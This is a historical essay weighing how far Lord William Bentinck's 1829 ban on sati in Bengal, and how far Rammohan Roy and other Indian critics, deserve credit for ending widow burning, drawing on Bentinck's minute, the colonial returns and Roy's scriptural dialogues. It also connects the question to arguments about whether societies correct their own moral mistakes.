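# Local reformers behind abolitions credited to outside powers

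## Abolitions credited to outsiders, and why the credit matters

Sati was the burning or burying alive of a Hindu widow with her dead husband. On 4 December 1829 Lord William Bentinck, who governed Bengal for the English East India Company, made it a crime there, and the ban is now the usual example of a foreign ruler ending a cruel custom. Popular histories also associate the ban with Rammohan Roy (also spelled Ram Mohan Roy), a Bengali religious reformer who had argued from Hindu scripture that no widow had to burn. According to the BBC's *Sati*, Bentinck consulted 49 senior army officers and five judges, then banned the practice in harsher terms than the leading Indian reformers had proposed, and 300 eminent Hindus led by Roy thanked him afterwards.

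Britons long credited only themselves with abolishing sati. Suzanne Blunn (2024), in *Sati and its abolition in British social and political discourses c. 1832-1895*, found tens of thousands of mentions of sati and its abolition in the newspapers, books and government records of the period. In 1895, a comic dialect encyclopaedia in a Blackburn newspaper included the line "Us English put a stop to th' awful custom". *The Times* cited the ban hundreds of times to defend British rule in India, and as late as 1928 Edward Thompson argued in his book *Suttee* that Indian self-government could not even have begun until sati was gone. Some reference entries still credit the British in their titles, such as EBSCO's *British Abolish Suttee in India*.

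In India the dispute is about Roy. In November 2025 Inder Singh Parmar, higher education minister of the state of Madhya Pradesh, called him a "British agent" who had acted on British directions. A spokesman for the opposition Congress party asked whether the abolition of sati was "also some form of British brokerage". Parmar apologised soon afterwards, as NDTV's *Madhya Pradesh Education Minister "Regrets" Calling Ram Mohan Roy A "British Agent"* and the Free Press Journal's *Higher Education Minister Inder Singh Parmar Repents For Comment* (2025) reported. In India's Parliament, the member for Roy's birthplace demanded that the minister be punished.

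### What sati was, and who died

The Sanskrit word *sati* means a virtuous woman, and Indians used it mainly for the faithful wife who died on the pyre. The political scientist Robert Hardgrave explains in *The Representation of Sati* (1998) that Europeans mistook it for the name of the practice and spelled it "suttee". English speakers now use "sati" for both the rite and the woman. A widow might burn with her husband's body, or later, sometimes years later, with his ashes or a token of him such as his sandals or turban. It was much rarer for a widow to be buried alive.

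According to the historian Barbara Ramusack's essay in World History Commons' *Long Teaching Module*, believers in sati held that a widow who died on her husband's pyre became a goddess and brought good fortune to both her birth family and her husband's. They marked the place with a stone or a temple, and pilgrims came to it for favours. A widow who lived faced a hard life. The Laws of Manu, a code compiled around 200 CE, forbade widows to remarry but allowed widowers to, and custom could require a widow to shave her head, give up her jewellery, wear plain white, eat one meal a day and stay away from weddings. Ramusack thinks this "cold" sati may have led some widows to choose the fire.

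Historians dispute when the custom began. Some date the earliest memorial stones to the sixth century CE. The custom was never widespread among Hindus. By the early nineteenth century it was most common among elite families in the princely states of Rajputana, in the north-west, and among a wider range of people in Bengal, in the east. From 1815 the Company's officials in Bengal compiled a yearly record of every case the police reported, with the widow's name, age and caste. They counted 8,134 deaths between 1815 and 1828.

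The historian Anand Yang (1987), in *The Many Faces Of Sati In The Early Nineteenth Century*, used these returns to work out who the women were. Bengal accounted for over 90 percent of the cases in the Company's three provinces, called presidencies. Within Bengal, the deaths clustered around Calcutta, the capital. Between 1815 and 1821, the district of Hughli averaged 94 deaths a year, Burdwan 66 and Nadia 61.

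By 1823 the custom of sati had spread well beyond the high castes, although the sati is usually pictured as a high-caste widow, often a young one. In Yang's breakdown of that year's 575 cases, 292 of the women were Sudras, the artisans and peasants (51 percent), 234 were Brahmans, the priestly order (41 percent), 35 were Kshatriyas, or warriors (6 percent), and 14 were Vaishyas, or merchants (2 percent). Brahman widows still ran a much higher risk than Sudra widows, since Sudras made up the bulk of the Hindu population and Brahmans a small part of it.

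Most of the women were also old by the standards of the time. In any given year almost half were 50 or over, and between two thirds and three quarters were at least 40 (Yang gives both figures). Of the 839 women who died in 1818, 123 were 70 or older and only 98 were 25 or younger. Some had been widows for decades. Lugnee, a woman in Bihar, burned herself at 90, twenty-five years after her husband's death.

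Many were poor as well. Hughli's officials classed 41 of the 79 husbands in the 1822 return as poor, 13 as middling and 25 as opulent, and in Burdwan that year only three or four of 40 left considerable property. This is hard to square with one common explanation of Bengal's high numbers, that local law gave widows a share in their husbands' estates and so gave relatives a motive to be rid of them. That explanation may hold for the richer families, but it cannot hold for most of the others.

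Yang concludes that sati was in part a form of ritual suicide by elderly women with little to look forward to. The returns are better evidence of the women's age and poverty than of their motives. Police officers and magistrates, all of them men, wrote the returns, and a constable's note that a widow went willingly is little evidence of what her relatives had said to her the night before. The University of Nottingham's *Sati*, drawn from the archive that holds Bentinck's papers, observes that nobody consulted the women during the long debate.

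Yang estimates that only about 0.2 percent of new Hindu widows in the Bengal Presidency burned on the pyre. He starts from an official estimate of 1824, which put the population at 50 million and the yearly death rate at 1 in 33, or about 1.5 million deaths. He takes a sixth of these, 250,000, as the number of Hindu women widowed that year, of whom some 600 burned. For Hughli, among the worst districts, he estimates 11,265 new widows in 1822, of whom 79, or 0.7 percent, died on the pyre. These figures are rough because they rely on death rates and age patterns that nobody had measured properly. The Hughli estimate also treats every man over 15 as married, which inflates the number of widows and so lowers the share who burned. Blunn cites a later paper in which Yang allows a range of 0.2 to 1.2 percent.

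The small numbers matter for the argument about credit because a custom that many revered but few households practised is easier to stop than one on which most families depend. Yang argues that sati had more support "in the spirit than in the actual practice", so a weak colonial administration could shake it with a single law.

### Who governed Bengal

The East India Company was a private trading company with posts on the Indian coast from the seventeenth century. Its army won battles at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764, which gave the Company control of the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* describes how the Company fell into financial crisis in 1772 and Parliament lent it money in exchange for recognition that the British state had final authority over its Indian lands. A 1773 law created the post of governor-general, with a council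 of four, and a 1784 law set up a Board of Control, whose six government appointees supervised the Company's policy from London. Bentinck, governor-general from 1828 to 1835, thus answered to the Company's directors and to British ministers, but to nobody in Bengal.

Parliament renewed the Company's charter for only twenty years at a time and could add conditions at each renewal. The 1813 charter required the Company to open India to Christian missionaries, as UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858* records, and missionaries became some of the loudest opponents of sati. The Company ruled until 1858, when the Crown took over after the revolt of 1857.

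Bentinck's regulation banning sati covered the Bengal Presidency, and Madras and Bombay soon passed similar ones. Sati at first stayed legal in the princely states, which made up large parts of India and were ruled by Indian princes rather than under direct British rule. According to Blunn, most of these states abolished it by the late 1840s, and it was prohibited across India in the 1860s.

### Three questions about credit

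An outside power is a state or organisation that can put pressure on the society whose practice is at issue but does not belong to it. The Company had governed Bengal for more than sixty years by 1829, but it was still an outside power because no Bengali had a say in who ran it. A local reformer is a member of the society who argues or organises against the practice, as Roy did. In an external account of a reform, the outside power's action decided the outcome, while in an internal account, local reformers or changes within the society did.

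Both accounts are claims about what would have happened otherwise. Someone who holds the external account of sati's abolition can admire everything Roy wrote and still think Bentinck would have banned the practice without him. Those who hold the internal account can accept that Bentinck signed the regulation but think the custom was dying out anyway, or that he would not have dared to sign without Indian allies.

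Much of the disagreement over who ended sati persists because the question can mean who first condemned the practice, who changed the law, or who changed what people did.

The Sanskrit writer Bana attacked sati in his romance *Kadambari* in the seventh century, long before Bentinck or Roy condemned it. In the sixteenth, the Mughal emperor Akbar tried to "prevent any woman being forcibly burnt", in words quoted on The Victorian Web. Sikhs and later Mughal officials also objected. Bana was an insider by any definition, but Akbar is harder to classify, since he was a Muslim ruling mostly Hindu subjects in a country where his dynasty had settled. Condemnation alone did not end the burnings, and the ban came more than a thousand years after Bana wrote.

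Bentinck gets the credit for the law that banned sati in Company territory. The preamble of his regulation, reproduced in LatestLaws' *The Bengal Sati Regulation, 1829*, supports the ban by stating that the "vast majority" of Hindus did not observe the practice. World History Commons describes him as "emboldened" by Indians such as Roy, which gives Roy a part in the law but not its authorship. The British later weakened the ban. According to research by the legal writer Manoj Mitta, reported by the BBC, the colonial government reduced the offence in 1862 from culpable homicide to abetment of suicide where the accused could claim the widow's consent. The government of independent India made it murder again in 1987.

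People's behaviour is the hardest of the three to trace. Yang finds in police reports that the yearly count of burnings soon fell to one or two in districts that had once had considerably more. He attributes this to the ban, the custom's small following and the active cooperation of Indian reformers. Nobody can measure the fall exactly, because the regular returns stopped when the practice became illegal. Ramusack points out that the law was hard to enforce because families usually cremated their dead within a day and British officials were few and far apart. If the burnings nevertheless became rare, many Bengali policemen, relatives and neighbours must have gone along with the ban.

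Law and behaviour also did not always change together. Returns from the district of Jessore show 30 satis in 1824, 16 in 1825, 3 in 1826 and none in the next two years, all before sati was outlawed. In *Rationale for banning Sati 1829*, a minute written for his council in November of that year, Bentinck attributed the drop to a British magistrate who had forbidden the rite without legal authority. In 1927, nearly a century after the ban, a crowd of about 5,000 watched and cheered as a Brahman widow burned at Barh, in Bihar.

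In the same minute, Bentinck considered whether Hindu society was giving up the custom on its own. Reported deaths across the presidency had fallen by 54 in a year. He wrote that if education had caused the fall, it would be unwise to disturb "this sure though slow process of self-correction". But he concluded that education was not the cause, and that opinion had not changed at all outside Calcutta's upper classes.

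### Why the long-term future comes into it

Self-correction here means a society's reversal of its own entrenched moral mistake without outside compulsion. Some writers who study how present choices will affect people many centuries from now rely heavily on it. One reason they give for preventing human extinction is the option value argument. Economists use "option value" for the benefit of delaying an irreversible decision while there is still something to learn. Extinction is irreversible, while survivors can still learn and choose better. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* applies the idea to settling space, a decision that people with "more moral and empirical insight" could make later. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* discusses a version in which we have almost nothing to lose and much to gain by letting our descendants decide.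 Both works go on to object to the argument.

It assumes that later people will notice grave mistakes and undo them. Past abolitions are some of the best evidence on whether societies do that, so it matters who gets credit for ending sati. If outsiders deserve the credit, both there and in most such cases, then the record shows that moral mistakes get corrected in a world of many separate societies, where one can put pressure on another. It is much weaker evidence about a closed order, meaning a political order that covers the whole world, because no independent society would exist outside it to apply that pressure.

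If the internal account is right, a closed order could keep what ended sati in Bengal, so long as it left its critics free to argue and organise. But Indians may have been able to condemn sati by themselves and still have needed a foreign government to outlaw it. In that case, a closed order would go on producing critics like Roy but might have nobody able to overrule the custom's defenders.

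## The case for the outside power: Bentinck's ban on widow burning

The best evidence for the external account comes from Bentinck's own papers, above all his minute of 8 November 1829, written four weeks before the ban. The strongest version of the account goes as follows. Sati was not dying out by itself, or not fast enough. The two governors-general before Bentinck detested the custom but left it alone. Roy, the best-known local reformer, advised Bentinck not to ban it openly. Bentinck banned it anyway, with the backing of British officers and judges, because by then nobody in India was strong enough to stop him. The burnings soon became rare.

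### Why earlier governors waited

From 1772 the Company's policy was to leave its subjects' religious customs alone. As governor-general, Lord Cornwallis refused to let a district official at Shahabad even talk a widow out of burning, according to Nancy Cassels's study of the ban, *Bentinck* (1965). Two of his successors, Lord Wellesley and Lord Hastings, thought at length about abolishing the custom, but neither did.

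Hastings feared how his army would react to a ban on sati, as he explained in a letter of November 1823 that Bentinck copied in part into the minute. About 800 widows had burned in a single year of his government. But the Bengal army took no men of low caste, and Hastings assumed that its soldiers saw sati as a matter of faith and family honour. He thought that suppressing it without their agreement would be "distinctly perilous". He believed that his personal influence over the troops could have persuaded them, but he never tried. Bentinck excused him because Hastings had been at war for most of his term.

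Lord Amherst, who came next, was under some pressure from London. In 1823 the Company's directors sent a despatch arguing against the usual objections to abolition, and hinted that they would be glad to hear it was safe. Amherst consulted his most senior officials and got contradictory answers, according to ibiblio's *Lord William Bentinck's Administrative Reforms*, a chapter from John Marshman's admiring Victorian history of India. In March 1827 he wrote that he could not recommend a ban. He trusted to "the diffusion of knowledge among the natives", as Mitta quotes him in *The unapologetic combativeness of 1829 Sati regulation*, and could not believe that widow burning would long survive the advance each year of "useful and rational learning".

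The yearly counts give Amherst's forecast some support. Reported deaths in the Bengal Presidency fell from 839 in 1818 to 463 in 1828. If they had kept falling at that average pace, the custom would have ended around 1840, after about 2,200 more women had burned from 1830 onwards. This estimate is rough and favours Amherst, because 1818 was the worst year in the returns and the fall might not have continued. But the external account can hold even if sati was already dying out. Bentinck might only have brought its end forward by ten years, but that would still have saved a great many lives.

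### Was the custom correcting itself?

Bentinck opened the minute by saying that he had the power to prevent hundreds of deaths a year, but that using it might endanger British rule, on which he thought improvements for millions of Indians depended. He had personal reasons to be careful. In 1806, when he was governor of Madras, Indian soldiers at Vellore had mutinied over what they took to be an attack on their religion, and the Company had recalled him. Most of the minute is therefore about whether a ban was safe, and he took it for granted that sati was wrong.

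Before turning to safety, Bentinck considered whether Amherst had been right, and education had already begun the "process of self-correction" that Amherst was wary of disturbing. The Nizamat Adalat, the Company's highest criminal court, had reported fewer burnings for 1828, but Bentinck thought other causes were more likely. Fewer people might have died that year, leaving fewer widows, since cholera had raised the number of burnings in 1824 and 1825. He thought it more likely that British officials had begun to show their disapproval more openly, and that the police under them had either prevented more burnings or reported fewer.

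Bentinck had little evidence for denying that education had played a part. He had only one year's change to go on, and he cited nothing to show what villagers thought. He conceded that Calcutta's upper classes were changing their minds, and since most of the deaths took place around the city, that change could have contributed to the fall. Still, his preferred explanation, the disapproval of British officials, fits Jessore, where the deaths fell to none under a magistrate who forbade them. If official disapproval also caused the wider fall, the outside power can be credited with the decline before the ban as well as after it.

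### Who might resist

To address whether a ban would be safe, Bentinck first considered where the deaths occurred. Of the 463 deaths in the 1828 return, 420 were in the Lower Provinces of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, including 287 in the Calcutta Division. The Upper Provinces, further up the Ganges, had only 43 in a population of nearly twenty million.

Bentinck thought revolt in the Lower Provinces impossible. He wrote with open contempt that the people there lacked courage and had submitted to rulers for centuries, and few of them served in the army. The big landlords owed their wealth to the Permanent Settlement of 1793, which had fixed the land tax for good, and they wanted British rule to continue. He had more respect for the people of the Upper Provinces, whom he called "bold and manly", but so few families there practised sati that he did not expect anyone to fight for it.

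He then gave examples of British officials who had stopped sati without trouble. No widow had burned within the jurisdiction of Calcutta's Supreme Court since the time of Sir John Anstruther, an earlier chief justice. Sir Charles Metcalfe had never allowed a burning in the Delhi territory. In Ghazipur the police had prevented sixteen burnings in the last year and seven in the year before, though Bentinck admitted they had used threats rather than persuasion. Disappointed families had complained to higher officials, but he found no case of anyone directly resisting an order. The Company had also overridden Hindu custom before, when it acted against infanticide and when it made Brahmans liable to the death penalty.

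The collector of Gaya had told Bentinck that the last Peshwa, the Hindu ruler of a large state in western India, had refused to allow sati. Bentinck had not checked the report, and he used it only to argue that Hindus did not all agree on their religious duty. If the report was true, a Hindu ruler had forbidden sati before Bentinck did, which weakens the case for crediting British power.

### What the officers and judges told him

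The army was a separate worry because Indian soldiers far outnumbered Europeans. In November 1828 Bentinck's staff sent a confidential circular to 49 officers whom the military department thought best able to judge the sepoys, the Company's Indian soldiers. Bentinck wanted no publicity. In a January 1829 letter that Cassels quotes, he warned that if people learned of the plan and the government then dropped it, the cause would suffer later.

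Of the 49 officers, five opposed any interference with sati. Twelve favoured abolition but not an outright prohibition by the government, and eight wanted magistrates and other officials to end the custom indirectly. Twenty-four, one short of a majority, wanted the total, immediate and public ban that Bentinck was about to impose. He took this as strong support, which it was in the sense that 44 officers wanted the custom to end.

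Bentinck answered that few of the doubters expected immediate trouble, and that they feared "a distant and undefined evil". But Brigadier E. P. Wilson, in a reply quoted by the University of Nottingham, advised strongly against a sudden ban because the sepoys' attachment to the British was "not so strong now as formerly". Wilson had not come across a sati in 32 years in India, but he thought there might well be resistance at Benares and Gaya, where the practice was more common.

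The civilians were more united. Four of the five judges of the Nizamat Adalat recommended immediate abolition in 1828, and all five did in 1829. The superintendents of police for the Upper and Lower Provinces both thought abolition could be carried out without danger. Bentinck had heard that nine-tenths of the officials in the country districts were in favour, though he admitted he had no documents to prove it. Marshman put the figure among civil officials at three-quarters.

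The critic Bentinck took most seriously was Horace Wilson, a Sanskrit scholar and secretary of the Hindu College in Calcutta. Wilson thought it was a dangerous evasion to argue that sati was not really part of Hinduism. Bentinck agreed, because nearly all Hindus believed the rite was sacred, whatever the texts said. The preamble to his regulation nonetheless denied that their religion required it. Wilson also predicted that Hindus would stop trusting British promises of toleration and would turn against European education and everything else the government offered them. Bentinck also expected distrust but thought it would soon pass.

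### Roy's advice

Roy had made a similar prediction when he spoke with Bentinck. Bentinck described him as a warm advocate of abolition, but Roy did not want a law. He thought the government could suppress the practice "quietly and unobservedly" by putting difficulties in the way and using the police. He expected Hindus to conclude from a public law that the English had tolerated their religion only while fighting for power and had broken their word after winning. He thought they would also fear that the English might next impose Christianity by force, as they remembered Muslim conquerors imposing Islam.

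This is the most useful passage in the minute for the external account, because the leading local reformer advised against the law he later became famous for, and the outside power passed it over his objection. Mitta concludes that the regulation went further than Roy had expected, and cites Roy's biographer Amiya P. Sen, who places him on the side of "restraint and caution". The only record of the conversation here is Bentinck's, but he had no obvious reason to invent advice that weakened his own case.

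Roy and Bentinck shared the same aim, though, and disagreed about method. Roy's plan also depended on the outside power, since the police he wanted to use worked for the Company. The twenty British officers who wanted abolition without a public ban gave Bentinck much the same advice as Roy did.

Bentinck admitted that the quiet method would probably work. It would cause less alarm, and the government could back out of it without losing face, but he rejected it for two reasons. First, Parliament required the Company to govern by law, so he could not tell magistrates to forbid something that the law allowed. Second, the British no longer needed to be indirect. Caution might have been wise when they had powerful neighbours, but "now that we are supreme" he wanted an open and general prohibition, resting on "the moral goodness of the act and our power to enforce it". In the six years since Hastings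 left, the Company had defeated Burma and taken the fortress of Bharatpur, whose resistance had given it a reputation out of proportion to its size.

He added that if he had not thought total abolition safe, he would have advised the government to stop interfering altogether. This strongly supports the view that British power decided the outcome, and it also means that the widows' rescue depended on how secure the British felt. Hastings and Amherst had condemned sati in much the same language, but it stayed legal under them.

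### What the regulation punished

India of the Past's *Sati Ban Regulation December 1829* reproduces the terms of the ban, Regulation XVII, and part of the government's letter reporting it to the directors.

The first duty fell on Indians. Landowners, their agents, local revenue officers and village headmen who learned of a planned sati had to tell the nearest police station at once. Anyone who deliberately withheld or delayed the report faced a fine of up to 200 rupees, or prison if he did not pay.

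The head of the police station then had to go to the place himself or send a deputy with one or more Hindu constables. They were to tell the crowd that the ceremony was illegal and try to persuade it to disperse. If the people went ahead, the police were to use all lawful means to stop them and arrest the leaders, or at least find out their names. If the police arrived too late, they had to investigate the death as they would any other unnatural death, and the magistrate had to bring those responsible to trial.

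Anyone who helped to burn or bury a widow was guilty of culpable homicide, even if she had chosen to die and asked for help. The penalty was a fine, with or without imprisonment. Judges could impose the death penalty on people who had used force, or who had helped to burn a woman too drugged or drunk to exercise her will. The regulation set no punishment for the widow herself.

Bentinck's own draft was milder than the final law. It treated some forms of assistance as a misdemeanour, and it had the police warn and advise but not forcibly prevent a burning, because he feared violence at the pyre. The judges of the Nizamat Adalat thought these precautions unnecessary. The council took their advice and relied on separate instructions to keep the police from acting too harshly. British judges thus made the law harsher than either Roy or Bentinck had proposed. Mitta thinks it was perhaps the only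 social law in 190 years of colonial rule that made no concession to orthodox feeling.

### The Dutch, French and Danish towns

Bentinck asked how other European powers dealt with sati in their small trading towns near Calcutta. His informant was William Carey, a missionary who campaigned against the custom. The Dutch had never permitted it at Chinsurah. The French stopped it within Chandernagore, but burnings could still take place in British territory. The Danes had not forbidden it at Serampore, because they followed the British example.

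The towns were close together on the same river, and their Hindu inhabitants had similar customs and beliefs. If Carey was right, the most likely reason widows burned in Serampore and not in Chinsurah was that the towns had different rulers. This supports the external account, since a local campaign or change of opinion would have spread from one town to the other. Three small towns and one missionary's word are weak evidence, but no closer comparison was available in Bengal at the time.

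Chandernagore also shows how little a local ban could achieve. A family in the French town could take the widow a short distance into British territory and burn her there, so the ban could keep sati out of the town without saving her life. The same thing happened around British towns. Hansard records a speaker telling the House of Commons in June 1821 that neither Madras nor Calcutta allowed sati, and that families took widows outside the boundaries. A ban over a wide area was much harder to avoid because cremation followed so soon after death. Bentinck's regulation covered the whole Bengal Presidency, so most mourners could not reach the border in time.

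### Did the burnings stop?

Bentinck's admirers had no doubt that his ban ended widow burning. According to Marshman, people attempted 25 burnings after the regulation passed, the police prevented them simply by stepping in, and neither the army nor the country showed any resentment. Within a few years, he wrote, sati was "a matter of history". But the Center for History and New Media describes an 1832 compendium in which James Peggs, a missionary who had campaigned for the ban, claimed that widows were still burning themselves and that the Company must enforce the law more vigorously.

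Neither man was neutral, since Marshman was praising a hero and Peggs wanted the government to do more. The police reports in which Yang found a steep local fall are better evidence, but they can't be compared with the yearly returns that ended with the ban, because before 1829 officials were recording a ceremony that was usually legal, and afterwards a crime they might not discover. Bentinck expected some families to bribe the police, and consoled himself that the bribes would act as a kind of fine. He had also suspected the police of reporting fewer burnings in 1828 only because their superiors disapproved, and the ban gave both families and police far stronger reasons to hide burnings.

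Concealment can hardly explain the whole fall, because sati was a public ceremony. The historian Jörg Fisch includes ritual and spectators, or at least witnesses, in his definition of such customs. Burning a widow in secret would have lost her family much of the honour the rite was supposed to bring, while burning her in public risked a report from the headman. Fisch also writes that important parts of Indian society have encouraged the custom since 1829 in defiance of the state's ban. Some burnings therefore certainly went unrecorded, but it is hard to believe that hundreds a year did.

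The speed of the decline also counts in the ban's favour, since schooling or changing beliefs could hardly have worked so fast. The revolt that Hastings had feared did not take place. Orthodox Hindus instead fought the regulation with petitions and an appeal to London. On this point Bentinck read the situation better than Roy, Horace Wilson or the more cautious officers, at least in the short run.

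### Humanitarian and imperialist

Historians have disagreed over how much credit Bentinck himself deserves for the ban. Thompson, in *Suttee*, called the credit "almost entirely personal". Cassels traces how this view weakened. Percival Spear wrote in 1940 that Bentinck had made the decision after a generation of "moral paralysis", but by 1958 Spear credited him only with doing more than his predecessors. In 1955 Geoffrey Seed still portrayed Bentinck as a heroic humanitarian, which Cassels calls a stereotype that ignores important evidence in Bentinck's papers. George Bearce argued that Bentinck's reforms in general served the interests of British rule.

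Cassels states her own position in her subtitle, "Humanitarian and Imperialist", and Bentinck's minute supports both words. He wrote that his first aim was to benefit the Hindus, and that each day's delay added a victim. Yet he had put the question off during 1829, because the army was uneasy about its pay and he did not want to give troublemakers an opportunity. One officer, Lieutenant-Colonel Todd, suggested that the government give up its tax on Hindu pilgrims at the same time, to prove that it had no designs on their religion. Bentinck kept the tax, which brought in a good deal of money. He also hoped that the ban would "wash out a foul stain upon British rule" and raise the character of the British nation. He thought that once Hindus had purer morals, they might cease to be "the slaves of every foreign conqueror".

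The external account is a claim about what decided the outcome, so mixed motives do not weaken it. Thompson's version is harder to defend, because many other Britons had been pressing for a ban. The Women's History Network, drawing on Fisch, reports that judges, district officials and police in the worst-affected parts of Bengal asked for prohibition between 1816 and 1818 and said it would not cause unrest. The University of Birmingham's *James Peggs and The Coventry Society for the Abolition of Human Sacrifices* dates Parliament's first published collection of papers on sati to 1820, the first debate, begun by the MP Thomas Fowell Buxton, to 1821, and the first petition to 1823. According to Hansard, an MP told the Commons in June 1825 that some of the most active magistrates in India thought a mere expression of British will would end the practice.

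Bentinck wrote that in banning sati the government was "only … following, not preceding, the tide of public opinion", by which he meant mainly the opinion of British officials and judges. So many of them favoured a ban that another governor-general might well have imposed one within a few years. But Amherst had faced much of the same pressure and chosen to wait, so it mattered who held the office.

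The ban's later fame has hidden how long the British hesitated. Major (2004), in *'Pious Flames'*, a history of Western views of widow burning, shows that Europeans had long had mixed feelings about the practice, and that officials spent about three decades trying to reconcile a ban with their promise of religious neutrality. The certainty that sati was indefensible, which many Britons now regard as simply Western, took hold in the early nineteenth century. Bentinck presented it as a view held by Hindus too. Near the end of the minute he claimed to write as "many enlightened Hindus think and feel", though Roy was the only one whose advice he reported.

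## The case for local reformers: Rammohan Roy and the Indian campaign

Bentinck reported the advice of only one of his "enlightened Hindus", but by November 1829 Hindu scholars had been arguing about sati in print for eleven years. According to the internal account, their argument made the ban possible. Successive governors-general had held back for fear of seeming to attack Hinduism. Indian critics then showed from Sanskrit texts that no widow had to burn, which allowed Bentinck to present his law as consistent with his subjects' religion. When orthodox Hindus protested, other Hindus defended the law in Calcutta and London. Roy advised Bentinck against a public ban, but he had spent the previous decade giving the government reasons for one. The Center for History and New Media counts his reading of scripture as a significant factor in persuading British officials.

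### The pandit of the Supreme Court

Roy was probably not the first to make the argument. Mrityunjay Vidyalankar was the head pandit, or adviser on Hindu law, at the Supreme Court in Calcutta. Historians usually date his opinion on sati to 1817, the year before Roy's first tract. The Serampore missionaries summarised it in a footnote to an article in their periodical in December 1818, but did not say when he had given it. The article reappeared in The Friend of India's *Essays Relative to the Habits, Character, and Moral Improvement of the Hindoos* (1823).

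By their account, Mrityunjay held that the law for a widow was brahmacharya, a life of self-denial, and that burning with her husband was only an alternative, which could never have the force of law. This was a modest claim, since he did not call sati a sin or ask anyone to forbid it. But the Company had promised to respect Hindu law, and forbidding something that Hindu law did not require would hardly break that promise.

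Mrityunjay was a Hindu scholar reasoning from Hindu texts, but he worked for a British court. In 1817 the government also asked the pandits of its chief civil court to set out the correct form of the rite. Indian scholars were giving opinions on sati partly because British officials wanted them, but their reasoning still belongs to the internal account.

### Roy's case from scripture

Roy came from an old Brahman family, knew Persian, Arabic and Sanskrit, and worked for the East India Company for about ten years. The University of Utah's introduction to his first tract on sati, *Translation of a Conference*, repeats a report that he watched in horror as his brother's widow burned in 1811 and vowed to end the custom. The tract had been circulating in Bengali for several weeks when he published it in English on 30 November 1818. He published a sequel in 1820 and included both in his *Translation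 of Several Principal Books, Passages, and Texts of the Veds* (1832).

Both tracts are dialogues between an Advocate of widow burning and an Opponent, who speaks for Roy. The Advocate first cites the ancient sages. According to Angira, a widow who burned would live in heaven with her husband for thirty-five million years, one for every hair on the human body. She would also wipe out the sins of three families, even if her husband had murdered a Brahman. Harita warned that a woman who refused would keep being reborn as a woman. The Advocate adds a verse from the Rig Veda, one of the oldest Hindu scriptures, in which a worshipper asks the fire to receive widows.

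The Opponent accepts that these passages are sacred law but asks which prevail when sacred laws conflict. Manu, the legendary author of the code named after him, directed a widow to live in self-denial until she died, eating only flowers, roots and fruit. The Opponent cites Vedic authority for the rule that whatever Manu laid down is wholesome, and another lawgiver, Brihaspati, for the rule that no law contrary to Manu's deserves praise. He concludes that Manu overrides Angira and Harita.

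The Advocate argues that the rule that a widow should burn and the rule that she should live in self-denial can both stand. He points out that Manu prescribes evening worship and another sage prescribes calling on the god Hari, yet nobody thinks one duty cancels the other. The Opponent answers that a worshipper can do both in a day, but a widow who burns cannot go on to live in self-denial. The Advocate then concedes that Angira was only exaggerating the merit of the pyre when he wrote that a virtuous widow had "no other way". The Opponent takes this as an admission that burning is optional, as Mrityunjay had held.

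A weakness in this part of Roy's case is that Manu never mentions sati, as P. V. Kane notes in his history of Hindu law. Manu prescribed a different life for widows, and Roy had to infer from this that he excluded burning. The Advocate reasonably replies that later lawgivers had added a second course that Manu had not discussed.

Roy had another reason for ranking self-denial above burning, which did not depend on Manu's silence. In the Bhagavad Gita, which he called the essence of all the scriptures, Krishna teaches that people who perform rites to reach heaven enjoy it for a time and are then reborn on earth. People who act without desire for reward can gain knowledge of God and be absorbed into him, which ends rebirth. A widow about to burn recited a vow that named heaven as her goal. The Advocate's most attractive promise, thirty-five million years in heaven, would therefore end in rebirth,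 while a widow who lived in self-denial could hope for permanent release.

The Advocate objects that this makes the promises of heaven a deception. The Opponent denies it. He explains that people ruled by desire would throw scripture aside if it offered them no rewards, so scripture gives them rites to restrain them, though elsewhere it expresses contempt for those rites. He concludes that learned men should never talk an ignorant widow into choosing the lower path.

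### The ropes and the bamboos

Even someone who rejected all of this had to explain how widows died in Bengal. The sages who praised burning required a widow to climb the flaming pyre by her own choice. Roy wrote that in Bengal, men tied her to the corpse, piled wood on her until she could not rise, and held her down with bamboos while others lit the fire. No lawgiver had authorised this, and he called it "deliberate female murder". If a widow lost her nerve, the same codes let her leave the pyre and do penance, or pay the price of a cow or a small sum in cowrie shells, which the missionaries valued at about eighteen pence.

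The Advocate defends tying widows to the pyre with ropes as the custom of the country. Roy's Opponent replies that the practice was recent and confined to Bengal, and that robbers in the hills could use the same excuse. In the second dialogue he adds that no pandit would acquit the Rajputs who killed their infant daughters because their ancestors had done it too.

The Friend of India used this argument to propose that the government ban only the use of force and make families follow their own rules exactly. Relatives would then fear that the widow might jump from the fire and disgrace them, and would talk her out of sati beforehand. Roy later gave Bentinck similar advice, to suppress sati by making it more difficult.

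The missionaries also gave an example of how weak a widow's consent could be. A man of about 25 died at Konnagar, near Serampore, leaving wives of about thirteen and sixteen who both said they wished to burn. The younger did. The elder was pregnant, and when others advised her to wait, she was at first so upset that she beat herself. A month after the birth, her husband's family called on her to keep her promise. By then she was living with her own parents, and she refused despite threats and reproaches. The missionaries had a strong motive to publish such a story, but it fits Roy's claim that many widows' willingness to burn depended on the people around them.

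### The pandits' answer and Roy's defence of women

The pandit Kasinath Tarkabagish replied to Roy in 1819 at the request of Kalachand Bose. His pamphlet was in Bengali with an English translation, so he too was addressing both Hindus and the British. He argued that several lawgivers who agreed could outweigh Manu. Brihaspati had condemned "whatever law" contradicted Manu, and Tarkabagish took the singular to mean that the rule applied only when a single lawgiver disagreed. He also defended tying widows to the pyre, saying the ropes kept parts of the body from falling out of the fire unburnt.

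Roy's reply in 1820 was partly ridicule. He pointed out that scripture also threatens hell to "the person" who strikes a Brahman, so by Kasinath's grammatical argument two men could beat one together without sin. He asked whether families used iron chains, since a common rope would burn through long before the body did. If promises of heaven were taken literally, he argued, offering Shiva a single ripe plantain would save thirty million lines of ancestors, and nobody would need to burn. He answered the counting of lawgivers more seriously, arguing that a majority prevails only among equals, so a hundred lesser authorities could not override the Veda, or Manu, whose law derived from it.

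Near the end of the second dialogue, the Advocate gives what he calls the real reason for burning widows. He says women are by nature unintelligent, irresolute, untrustworthy, passionate and without virtue. A widow may not remarry and will find a life of self-denial hard, he argues, so she may disgrace her family if she lives. He says families therefore teach girls from childhood to expect the pyre, and tie widows down in case they try to escape.

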